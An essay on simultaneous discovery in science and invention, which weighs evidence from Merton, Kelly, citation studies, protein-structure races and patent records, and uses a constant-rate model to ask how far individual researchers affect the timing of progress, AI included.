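# Simultaneous discovery in machine learning and what it shows about the limits on research

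## What simultaneous discovery is, and how it could reveal what limits research

Simultaneous discovery occurs when two or more people independently discover the same thing at about the same time. In November 2016, two groups of machine learning researchers, one centered on Google Brain and the other at DeepMind and Oxford, published the same mathematical technique for training neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to handle choices among discrete options. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) called it Gumbel-Softmax in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, while Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) called it the Concrete distribution in *The Concrete Distribution*. Each group acknowledged the other's parallel work.

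If either group had spent that year on something else, the field would still have had the device that month. People who cite such cases usually say the field had been waiting for computing power, or ideas, or data, and often conclude that no single researcher or laboratory does much to change the timing of progress. That conclusion matters to anyone who forecasts AI or wants to pause its development, and to a researcher deciding whether a safety project is worth a year of work. Whether a pair of dates can support it depends on the kind of coincidence and on how often such coincidences happen.

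### Multiples, rediscoveries and copies

A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people or groups made independently. A *singleton* is a discovery that only one person or group made, as far as the record shows. The *gap* is the time between the first and second independent appearances of a discovery. In practice, this usually means the time between two publications, because outsiders can rarely tell when someone first had the idea. For the 2016 pair, the gap was under a month.

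The sociologist Robert Merton popularized the word "multiple". Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, applied it both to discoveries made at nearly the same time and to cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery made years before. These are worth separating because they suggest nearly opposite things about timing. Simultaneous discovery, as when Louis Cailletet and Raoul Pictet liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877, suggests that several people were close to a result at once. Later rediscovery, as when three botanists in 1900 found the laws of heredity that Gregor Mendel had presented in 1865, suggests that one person could reach a result decades before anyone else did, and that the rest of the field took no notice.

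Copying is a third case, and it can look like either of the others. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently worked backwards from a sample of Goodyear's rubber. In England, Peter Durand patented a method of preserving food that seems to have been Nicolas Appert's. Potter (2025) describes both examples in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* but excluded them because a copy is not evidence that the second person would have made the invention independently.

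Potter looked for second inventors of about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. If a plausible earlier description or a serious failed attempt is enough, 105 of the inventions (55%) were multiples. If the second effort must have worked or nearly worked, 72 (38%) were. The transistor meets only the looser definition. Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar device in 1926, and Bell Labs came across the patent when it went to file its own in 1948, but Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working transistor with the materials of the day. Potter doesn't count Lilienfeld as a co-inventor, but still counts the transistor as a multiple because the case bears on whether somebody else would have had the idea.

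Studying simultaneous discovery also requires deciding when two discoveries are the same. Historians do this case by case. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) used a rule that a computer can apply to more than 40 million journal articles. Two papers are multiples if each independently displaces the same earlier reference, meaning that later authors cite the new paper in place of the old one. Such papers play the same role in the literature, but their contents could be quite different, so the rule is looser than most people's idea of "the same discovery".

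### Compute, ideas and data

Machine learning research has three main inputs. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers need it for the finished model and for the many trial runs that come before it. The compute used for trial runs is called experimental compute. *Ideas* are the methods, such as how to lay out a network, adjust it after a mistake and score its answers. This input includes the people who think of the methods and write the code. *Data* is what the model learns from, such as text, images, recorded games or problems with checkable answers.

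A *bottleneck* is the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given time. The simplest way to compare inputs as different as computer chips and people is to consider the same percentage increase in each. In an invented example, 10% more compute would speed up a field by 5%, 10% more researchers by 3%, and 10% more data by 1%. Compute is then the bottleneck, but the other two inputs also limit progress, so a laboratory that could only hire would still gain by hiring.

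In the strict sense, a bottleneck alone sets the rate of progress. Research has a bottleneck of this kind only if no input can substitute for another. Usually some substitution is possible. For example, a researcher short of compute can run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. The bottleneck can also differ between groups, so a lack of chips can limit a university group in the same year that a lack of good ideas limits a large company.

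A cluster of discoveries soon after some input becomes available is evidence that people had been waiting for that input. In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn asked why the airplane arrived when it did and not ten years earlier. Part of his answer was that it needed a light and powerful engine, and a steam engine would not do. Nobody can succeed without such an engine, however many people try. Once it exists, everyone who was waiting for it can go ahead, and several of them may finish close together.

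A cluster of discoveries doesn't by itself show which input made them possible, though. Cheaper chips, a new dataset or a recent, widely read paper could each produce the same bunching of dates. Telling them apart requires knowing what changed shortly beforehand, and it helps a great deal to know who tried earlier and failed. Lilienfeld's patent is perhaps more informative than a simultaneous discovery would be, because it shows that the idea existed while the materials were still missing. Such records are scarce, and Merton complained that historians usually know which scientists solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed.

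### The lists

The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber drew attention to parallel inventions in 1917, and in 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the list that almost everyone has cited since. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a short online summary of their paper, puts the number of cases at 148. Ogburn and Thomas took the cases from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, biology and mechanical invention. The list includes the telephone (Bell and Gray, 1876), calculus, sunspots, natural selection and the typewriter.

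Ogburn and Thomas's list credits four observers with discovering sunspots in 1611, but it also pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who wrote on hydrostatics some eighteen centuries later. Ogburn and Thomas marked several entries, including the telescope and the steamboat, as disputed. They said their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was sometimes more complete than another's.

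Merton returned to the subject in 1961 with 261 examples, by Potter's count. He now made a bolder claim, quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are in principle multiples and singletons are what need explaining. He also noticed that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, since people had been rediscovering it for at least a century and a half.

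The economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists show only that several people can have the same idea. Nobody compiling them surveyed discoveries in general, so they don't give the share that were multiples. Ogburn argued that a long list of singletons, discoveries made only once, would prove little either, because nobody has reason to reinvent something that is already widely known. Both points seem right. A singleton may be a discovery that nobody else could have made, or one that others would have made soon afterward if they hadn't read about it first.

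### The constant-rate model

A small model makes that difference precise. Suppose the first discoverer of a result had never worked on it. The *rediscovery rate*, written h, is the rate per year at which somebody else would find it. When h is small it is close to the chance that someone finds the result in a given year. When h is large it is better to read it as a speed: h = 4 means a pace of one discovery every three months. If h stays constant, the chance that others find the result within t years is

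1 − e^(−ht)

and the expected delay without the first discoverer is 1/h years.

We can derive the formula by dividing each year into n short slices. The chance that someone finds the result in any one slice is about h/n, so the chance that nobody finds it for t years is about (1 − h/n)^(nt), which approaches e^(−ht) as the slices shrink. Integrating e^(−ht) over all t ≥ 0 gives the average wait, 1/h.

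| Rediscovery rate h | Expected delay | Found within 3 months | Found within 1 year | Found within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 months | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 2.5% | 10% | 86% |
| 0.025 | 40 years | 0.6% | 2.5% | 39% |

Clancy does the same calculation with yearly chances. If others have a 2–3% chance of finding an idea each year, the chance that it is still unfound after twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. A modest difference in the yearly chance can therefore determine whether other researchers would probably have made a discovery within a generation or could easily have missed it.

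The rate depends on how many people are looking. If forty groups work on a problem independently, and each alone would need ten years on average, their rates add up to h = 4 and the expected delay is three months. With only one group, h is 0.1 and the expected delay is ten years, although the problem is no harder. Merton made the same point in words against funders who wanted to cut "wasteful duplication". He argued that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, and that nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely in a given time. If funders paid for one group where there had been many, the discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for some years.

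Two papers can appear a month apart even when the result would have taken years longer without the first, so h can't be read directly from the gap. Suppose news of a result takes three months to reach everyone who might have found it, after which they stop looking. With h = 4, 63% of discoveries get a second discoverer in time, and the average gap among those is about five and a half weeks. With h = 0.1, only 2.5% do, but their average gap is about six and a half weeks. The average gaps are similar, but without the first discoverer the result would be delayed by three months on average in the first case and ten years in the second.

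The two cases differ in how often pairs occur. If a discovery is chosen in advance and then turns out to be a multiple, that is decent evidence of a high h. A collection of famous pairs is much weaker evidence about discovery in general, because if slow discoveries outnumber fast ones by twenty-five to one, they will produce about half of all recorded pairs.

The constant rate is a simplification, and Clancy names two ways it can fail. The chance of finding a missed idea may rise as the surrounding knowledge fills in, or fall as the field moves on to other things. Ideas also differ, and important ones probably draw more searchers. These differences can badly distort estimates of the average delay. If half of all discoveries have h = 4 and half have h = 0.1, the average delay is just over five years, but averaging the two rates first and then taking 1/h gives about six months.

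Some evidence suggests that rates vary this much. If every discovery had the same h and the same time for a second discoverer to appear, the number of extra discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events, and very large counts would be rare. Li and colleagues found a long tail of large counts instead. Their loose rule for what counts as the same discovery may explain part of the tail, but wide variation in h would also produce one.

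### Three readings

The first reading of simultaneous discovery is that discoveries come once their prerequisites are in place, so h is close to zero until the missing input arrives and high soon afterwards, whoever is working on the problem. The second is that most discoveries depend on who is looking, so h is low for the typical result and the famous pairs are exceptions. The third is that simultaneity mainly reflects shared information and chance, since people who read the same papers and work on the same problems will sometimes finish together whether the scarce input is compute, ideas or data.

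## The case that discoveries come when their prerequisites do

Merton gave the first reading its standard form in 1963, when he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable when prerequisite kinds of knowledge and tools accumulate" and when enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. People who quote the sentence sometimes leave out its second half, which matters as much as the first because the rediscovery rate h also depends on how many people are looking.

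### Merton's inversion

Many discoveries have only one known discoverer, which is odd if discoveries are inevitable in this way. Merton answered by reversing the usual view. He treated singletons as the exceptions and thought that most of them were multiples that publication had cut short. Once a result is in print, anyone who was close to it drops the work or presents it as a confirmation, and historians record one name. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes singletons, on this account, as "merely forestalled multiples". The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009), in *Progression of the Inevitable*, gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who set aside a group of questions after seeing several other authors take them up.

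Abandoned work seldom leaves a record, so Merton had to argue indirectly. One of his cases, retold in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was Henry Cavendish, who kept many of his results to himself. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. The case is about as close to a controlled test as history offers, because Cavendish's unpublished work could hardly have discouraged anyone else from pursuing the same results. It supports Merton's claim that the discoveries would have come anyway, but it is weaker evidence about when, since Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law more than forty years before Georg Ohm published it.

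Merton's other evidence came from how scientists behave. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1970) argued that they know someone else may get there first and act on it, doing things they would have little reason to do if they expected no rivals. Norbert Wiener hurried to finish some work in potential theory because he knew Georges Bouligand was after the same result, but Bouligand beat him by a day by depositing a sealed envelope at the French Academy. William Ramsay telegraphed Paris as soon as he had isolated helium. Mikhail Lomonosov got the Russian Academy of Sciences to hold a special meeting so that his paper on electricity would not lose its novelty.

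Merton and Elinor Barber also examined 264 multiples in detail. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% led to a serious fight over priority, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton thought the share fell because scientists had come to expect parallel discoveries and so were slower to suspect theft.

Surveys also support this case. Kelly cites one by Warren Hagstrom, who asked 1,718 American academic scientists in 1974 whether others had ever anticipated their work. About 46% said once or twice, and another 16% said three times or more. But these are percentages of scientists, each of whom has many results, so most results could still have had only one discoverer. If each result had a 5% chance of being anticipated, 64% of scientists with twenty results each would have been anticipated at least once, which is close to Hagstrom's 62%.

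The rush to publish is even weaker evidence, because researchers whose careers depend on publishing first will hurry even if they have only a small chance of being beaten. Merton's inversion is hard to refute, since any singleton can count as a forestalled multiple unless somebody can show that nobody else was close. But we can't use it to work out how many singletons were about to become multiples.

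### Kelly's three kinds of evidence

Kelly makes a more sweeping claim, that "if inventor X does not produce it, inventor Y will." He admits that real proof would require running history again, and offers three kinds of evidence instead. The first is that some measurable trends keep their pace whatever people do to shift them. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The second is that inventions appeared in much the same order on continents with little or no contact. The third is that most inventions and discoveries have had more than one independent author.

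Moore's law seems the weakest of the three. Chipmakers used the trend as a target and spent as much as they needed to meet it, so the steady pace may partly reflect their sustained effort.

The best example of independent discovery comes from the Second World War. Secrecy separated the nuclear physicists of the warring countries, and sometimes teams within one country, so copying is unlikely. The historian Spencer Weart found that six of these teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and three places in the United States, each worked out the four-factor formula, which gives the conditions for a chain reaction to sustain itself. A Japanese team came close. The prerequisite, the discovery of nuclear fission, had come only at the end of 1938. This is the pattern the first reading predicts, a long stretch with h near zero and then a burst.

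But the six formulas weren't quite the same. The teams used different notation and assumptions, and only two built the result into their experiments, while the other four treated it as mere theory. Kelly takes this to mean that the core of a discovery is inevitable but its form is not. He applies this to the light bulb, which by one count had 23 inventors before Edison. He thinks some kind of electric bulb was bound to come, but not necessarily one with a carbonized bamboo filament.

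This distinction is sensible, but it makes inevitability depend on how loosely one describes the discovery. The inventor Danny Hillis told Kelly that tens of thousands of people may conceive of an invention, that fewer than one in ten of them see how it might work, and that the number falls about tenfold again at each later stage. By that count, thousands of people came up with electric light, but perhaps only one produced a bulb that people would buy. Anyone arguing from multiples therefore has to decide how specifically to describe a discovery before counting the people who made it.

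Kelly compared the order in which prehistoric inventions appeared in different parts of the world, using a catalog by the archaeologist John Troeng. It lists 53 inventions that appeared separately in Africa, western Eurasia and a region covering East Asia and Australia, 22 of which people in the Americas also made. Kelly found a correlation of 0.93 across the first three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this similarity is logically necessary, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. Kelly points to other regularities that logic doesn't explain, such as rock art always coming before sewing.

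The regions were not fully isolated, though. Land connects Africa and Eurasia, and the first Americans could have brought the older inventions with them. A high correlation also doesn't mean the dates were close. Two regions could follow exactly the same sequence five thousand years apart.

### The argument from the technology tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this idea to AI most directly in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop "the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses now.

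Each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on lens grinding and electric lighting on the generation of electricity. These dependencies form a tree that nobody designed and that limits what people can build at any given time. This is hard to dispute, but it only shows that inventions can't come early. To show that they also don't come late, Barnett and colleagues observe that independent inventors often reach the same technology soon after it becomes possible, and that isolated societies end up with the same basic technologies.

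Their main example of the first is the process that still produces the world's aluminum. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found that they could dissolve aluminum oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and separate out the metal with an electric current. Neither knew of the other's work. The two methods match unusually closely, down to the solvent, so they don't seem the same only because they are loosely described. This is strong evidence that h was high for this process in 1886. Barnett and colleagues don't say what had changed shortly before, so the case can't show that the process arrived soon after its last prerequisite.

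For the second observation, they compare Spain with the Aztec empire that Hernán Cortés reached in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that "there is often only one efficient method of solving problems that societies face". According to *Human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic has replied that the outcomes of the technology tree diverge. Both sides can probably find examples because, as Kelly noted, societies look alike in outline but differ in detail.

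The wheel is a doubtful item on their longer list of technologies that distant civilizations developed independently. Kelly notes that archaeologists have found no wheeled carts in the ancient Americas except toys, so people there had the idea but didn't use it for transport. Defenders of the first reading may well be right that a prerequisite was missing, perhaps large draft animals. But if the only sign of a missing prerequisite is that the invention came late, the case can't also count as evidence that inventions come when their prerequisites do.

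The essay has one dated example from AI, OpenAI's GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, that the compute needed for a model at GPT-4's level first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If both dates are right, somebody used the hardware within about two years, which at least rules out a long period when the world had enough chips for such a model and nobody tried to build one.

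The two years between 2020, when the hardware seems to have become sufficient, and OpenAI's training of GPT-4 in 2022 don't show that chips determined when the model was built. The compute needed to reach a given level depends on the methods, which were improving. With the methods of 2020, a model as good as GPT-4 would probably have taken more compute than OpenAI used in 2022, so the hardware may have become sufficient later than 2020. Nvidia's revenue also reflects what its customers chose to buy, so this prerequisite depended partly on the decisions of people who wanted to train models. The two-year gap also doesn't measure how much OpenAI mattered. For that, we would need to know how much later another laboratory would have built such a model without OpenAI's example.

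The writers have a commercial stake in the conclusion. They work at Mechanize, whose aim, as quoted in Drago's *Technocalvinism*, is "the full automation of the economy". They open their essay with the question of whether to build AI agents that replace workers, argue that attempts to forgo such technology will fail, and end by advertising for software engineers. Drago, who rejects their determinism, runs an AI company too. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence that nobody hand-picked.

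### Finding multiples in citation records

Li and colleagues provide some. Their method relies on the disruption index, a score for how far a paper has replaced the work it built on. For a given paper,

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and Nₖ the number that cite the references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1.

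Li and colleagues took 12,564 journal papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They found each paper's most-cited reference and treated papers that shared one as siblings, meaning multiples of one another. They found a long tail in the sizes of these groups and in three other datasets, including Merton's list and the psychologist Dean Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples rather than as singular events.

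A long tail doesn't establish that, because the smallest groups are usually the most common in distributions of this shape. Li and colleagues also don't report how many of the 12,564 papers had no sibling.

It is also doubtful that siblings are the same discovery. Li and colleagues show that a disruptive paper and its top reference share a research field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% if fields were assigned at random. But papers mostly cite their own field, so a fairer comparison would have been with ordinary papers and their top references. A field such as molecular biology also contains thousands of separate problems. One of their examples is John Nash's 1951 paper on game theory, whose top reference is the 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. That book also set out a theory of how to choose under risk. A paper that displaced it on that subject would be a sibling of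 Nash's paper, though the two might have almost nothing in common.

Two papers that share a reference may still not be independent, because the later author may have read the earlier paper, and the rule doesn't check for this. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. The main figure in *Is Science Inevitable?* is even titled, in part, "Multiple Discoveries are not independent". The method does better with Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who reached the same result separately in 1936.

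Another problem with the index is that it misses genuine multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that twin papers often cite each other. If two papers report the same discovery, and every later paper cites both but none of the older work, each twin scores 1. But if the first twin also cites the second, the second becomes one of the first's references, so every later paper moves from Nᵢ to Nⱼ and the first twin's score drops to −1.

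Real cases come close to this. Peter Higgs cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had published the same mechanism for giving particles mass shortly before him in 1964. Kim and colleagues calculate that this citation lowered the score of Higgs's paper from 0.28 to −0.27. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, on the same day and cited each other. The score of the higher-scoring paper fell from 0.80 to −0.64. A sample restricted to scores above 0.2 would exclude both of these papers, which report two of the best-documented simultaneous discoveries in physics.

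Li and colleagues' study covers machine learning less well because it excluded conference papers, and machine learning researchers publish much of their important work at conferences. They did compute a score for the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, because scientists in a survey had nominated it as a breakthrough. It scored 0.03, well under their threshold. The Gumbel-Softmax and Concrete papers of 2016 would also be missing.

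Kim and colleagues propose a different measure. They give each paper two positions in a space of many dimensions, one reflecting the work it drew on and the other reflecting how later papers used it. A program learns the positions from random walks along chains of citations, so a single citation can't move them far. The farther apart a paper's two positions are, the more disruptive it was. If two papers' later-use positions are closest to each other, the papers may report the same discovery.

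Among about 332,000 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society, the method found 18,417 such pairs published in the same year. Kim and colleagues then read the 80 papers that had more than 300 citations. They judged 34 to be independent simultaneous discoveries, because their authors acknowledged the parallel work in the text. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers, and the remaining 16 were neither. So even with a more careful search for similar papers, fewer than half of those checked were independent. The method is good for finding candidates, but it can't measure what share of all discoveries are multiples, because it starts from the closest pairs.

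The citation studies therefore support the first reading less than their titles suggest. The wartime formula and the aluminum process are better evidence, though they are only two cases.

### From what to when

Even if the first reading is right about what people discover, its defenders need a further premise to make a claim about timing: that nobody has much freedom over when discoveries happen. Their own examples make this doubtful. By 1519 the Spanish had steel, guns and oceangoing ships, and the Aztecs had none of these, so two societies that Barnett and colleagues place on the same path were many centuries apart on it.

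Individuals may also affect when a discovery is made. Kelly concedes that Albert Einstein was ahead of his time by "maybe 10 years". But he bases this estimate on a figure that Einstein's biographer, Walter Isaacson, gave as a minimum. Isaacson thought that somebody else would have found relativity, but "not for at least ten years or more".

Merton's own account of genius allows for such delays. He called a great scientist "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists", meaning that others would eventually make the same discoveries, though it would take many of them. How long it would take depends on how many there are. In an invented example, an ordinary scientist working alone needs thirty years on average to solve a problem, and a great one is equivalent to thirty ordinary ones. The discovery is inevitable with or without the great scientist, but losing them raises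 the expected wait from six months to a year if thirty ordinary scientists are also working on the problem, and from about eleven months to ten years if only three are.

Several people who hold this view accept that discoveries could come earlier or later. Li and colleagues conclude that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape "how and when" breakthroughs happen. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology, and their advertisement invites engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", which implies that more engineers would bring the date forward.

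## The case that most discoveries have no second discoverer

Lists of multiples can't show how common multiples are, because the people who compiled them didn't count discoveries in general. Estimating the rate requires starting with discoveries that weren't chosen for being multiples and then looking for second discoverers. Several researchers have done this, and most of the rates they found are low. These rates are the main evidence for the second reading, that the typical discovery depends on who is looking and has no second discoverer.

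### Asking scientists

Kelly cited Hagstrom's survey of American scientists as evidence that inventions are inevitable, but the survey also contains some of the best evidence for the opposite view. Hagstrom published it in *Competition in Science* (1974). By Clancy's account, it covered 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966. (Kelly's figure of 1,718 is the number of people in part of the analysis.)

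The 63% who said someone had anticipated them at least once were describing their whole careers, so another of Hagstrom's questions is more useful for estimating the risk per project. He asked how concerned the scientists were that somebody might anticipate their current research, and 1.2% replied that somebody already had. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects and that the risk was constant throughout, which makes the chance of being anticipated about 2.5% per project.

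This estimate is based on the answers of about 23 people. It is probably too low, because some scientists wouldn't yet have known that a rival had beaten them, and others would have dropped the project and no longer considered it current. It also leaves out the rivals who finished first. If they are included, about 5% of projects would belong to a pair.

The survey is also sixty years old. In *For Money or Glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2008) compared it with a similar survey from about thirty years later and found that scientists had become more secretive. In 1998 only 13% of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current work with everyone doing similar research. Secrecy correlated most strongly with worry that a rival would publish first. It affects the count of multiples because a team that doesn't know about its rival will finish the project. Two fields with the same rediscovery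 rate can therefore produce different numbers of multiples.

### Protein structures

Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, offers a much better count. Researchers have to upload a structure to the Protein Data Bank before publishing it, and the bank keeps it confidential until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload structures of the same protein before either becomes public, they almost certainly worked independently. The bank also groups proteins by similarity, so nobody has to judge from the text whether two papers report the same discovery.

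Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, examined 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017 and found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 projects, or just under 5% of the total. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex on March 27, 2013. A team at Leiden University uploaded the same structure a week later, although it had collected its data seven months before Irvine had. Irvine's structure became public that June and Leiden's in August, and the Leiden team reported that the two were essentially the same.

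The main result, 2.9%, is the chance that a project loses a race between upload and release. Clancy describes it as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer, but the share of proteins that had a race is higher. The bank contains 30,153 groups of similar proteins, and 1,611 races would be about 5% of them.

Even this is an undercount. Hill and Stein left out the closest races, in which the two structures became public within two weeks of each other. Their main count also excludes teams that had collected data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's became public. In a separate analysis they found 1,778 such teams, compared with 979 that had already uploaded. Including them would nearly triple the number of losing teams, and there must be others that gave up and left no record.

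Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would beat a very promising finished project to publication. The average answer was 27%. In fact, rivals beat 2.9% of all projects, and 8.1% of those in which one of the teams had published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, a group closer to the project in the question. Merton took scientists' hurry as a sign that they had rivals. These biologists did have rivals, but their average estimate was at least three times the actual risk.

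### New terms, paired papers and patents

Outside structural biology, it is harder to say what counts as one discovery. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (2020), Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues used new technical terms as a proxy. They looked for terms that were new to a collection of papers by people interested in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health. Clancy reports that 3,488 of the terms that were new between 2007 and 2011 appeared again in a later year. For 197 of these (5.6%), more than one paper had introduced the term in the same year.

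Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible, because one author may have written several of the papers. But Painter and colleagues checked for this in five terms that reappeared in every later year. After they merged papers with overlapping authors, each term still had at least three independent introductions.

A better reason to doubt the 5.6% is that a new term isn't necessarily a discovery. The five terms were "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome", which scientists elsewhere were already using. The five papers that brought in "triglyceride" in 2009 included a study of rat lungs and one of metabolic disease in Samoans, so the teams had not made the same discovery in any ordinary sense.

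In *Idea twins*, Bikard (2020) looked for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together inside the same parentheses. Bikard's reasoning, given in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, is that scientists cite two papers this way when they credit both teams with one discovery. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs among the 29.3 million biomedical papers in PubMed.

Dividing the number of pairs by the number of papers understates how often multiples happen, because the program could recognize a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full. Clancy couldn't determine how many papers met these conditions. If one in ten did, there would be a pair for every 270 eligible papers, and if one in a hundred did, a pair for every 27. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses cases where one team got nearly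 all the citations or the other abandoned its project. Bikard intended the pairs for studying why one of two similar ideas succeeds, and they are better suited to that than to estimating a rate.

Patents give the lowest rate of simultaneous discovery. Until 2013, US law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. If two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012, which gives a rate of 0.02%, roughly a hundredth of the rate for papers.

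An interference could happen only if both inventors applied, though, and inventors who come across an existing patent have good reason to give up. Rejected applications show much more overlap. Examiners used about 14% of the 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 as grounds for rejecting an application from the following decade as not new. Many applicants could get around such a rejection by narrowing their claims. In separate data, 56% of applications received a novelty rejection and 32% failed, so Clancy reasons that at most 57% of novelty rejections ended the application. That would mean inventors reinvented at most 8% of patented inventions within a decade, or about 0.8% a year.

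Some of the inventors counted in that 8% had probably read the earlier patent and tried to work around it, so even this figure doesn't count only independent inventions. The rate in US patent records is 0.02%, 8% or 14%, depending on what we accept as a second invention, which is a good reason not to trust any single rate from them.

### What the rates imply over twenty years

All of these studies count people who found the same thing at about the same time, which doesn't tell us how long a discovery would have taken without its first discoverer. To estimate that, Clancy assumes that a project takes a year, that a rival has a 2–3% chance of publishing the same result in that year, and that this chance would stay the same in later years if the first team gave up. These assumptions give the 54–67% chance that an idea is still undiscovered after twenty years. If each project takes two years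 instead, the range is 74–82%.

The calculation that makes most discoveries look fragile depends heavily on the period the 2–3% covers, which for proteins is much less than a year. Hill and Stein's 2.9% is the risk during the two to six months between upload and release. If that wait averages four months, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.971³, or 8.4%, and the chance that a structure remains unsolved after twenty years is 17%.

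| Basis of the estimate | Chance per year | Still unfound after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clancy's upper bound from rejected patent applications | 0.8% | 85% |
| Clancy's range for papers, two-year projects | 1–1.5% | 74–82% |
| Clancy's range for papers, one-year projects | 2–3% | 54–67% |
| Hill and Stein's protein races, four-month wait | 8.4% | 17% |
| Clancy's illustration for an important paper | 10% | 12% |

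The protein result varies with the wait, from 3% still unsolved if the wait is two months to 31% if it is six. Even 31% is well below Clancy's range for papers, so the most careful count of rivals suggests that somebody else would probably have solved a typical structure within twenty years. This is a poor guide to science in general, because few other fields have such a clear list of things to discover and such a standard way of discovering them. Structural biologists mostly work on known proteins, and X-ray crystallography accounts for 91% of the structures.

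The protein calculation may also overstate the long-run rate. Teams often finish when a new method has brought their rivals equally close, so the risk in those few months could be unusually high.

Every row of the table treats the yearly chance of rediscovery as constant over time and the same for all ideas. If ideas differ, more of them remain unfound than the table suggests. Suppose one idea in ten has a 30% chance each year and the other nine have none. The average is still 3%, but after twenty years 90% are unfound instead of 54%.

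A rate that rises over time has the opposite effect. If h(s) is the rediscovery rate s years from now, the chance that nobody finds the result within t years is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

If h stays at 0.02, the chance that no one else has made the discovery after twenty years is 67%. If h starts at 0.02 but doubles every five years, because more people enter the field or the missing tools become cheaper, the integral of h over those twenty years is about 2.16 and the chance falls to 11%. A rate estimated from a field of steady size could therefore be badly wrong for one growing as fast as machine learning.

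### When scientists lose touch with each other

Wars and state secrecy sometimes keep results from spreading for years, which gives other people a chance to find them independently. Clancy describes a study of one such case, the First World War, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. After 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences between the two sides largely stopped. The share of citations to work from the other side fell by 85%.

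Iaria and colleagues translated the titles of scientific papers into English and compared each with the five most similar titles from various groups of countries. Before the war, an American paper resembled its closest matches from Germany and its allies about as much as its closest matches from the United States. During the war the German matches became less similar every year. The gap stopped growing after the war but did not fully close.

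Separated scientists seem to have soon turned to different topics, but titles show what people worked on, not what they would have discovered. The two sides also had different military needs, which might have led them to different research even if the journals had arrived on time. The war was also too short to show the effect of twenty years of separation.

The Cold War separation lasted much longer, and Clancy describes it using Borjas and Doran's study of Soviet and American mathematics. From the 1930s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov developed important results in probability, and over the next four decades he trained a school of talented students in Moscow, including Vladimir Arnold. American mathematicians did far less work in those subfields than the size of their profession would suggest. In 1990, when contact was easier, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the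 *New York Times* about a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years, despite asking everyone in America who might know how. Soviet mathematicians had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

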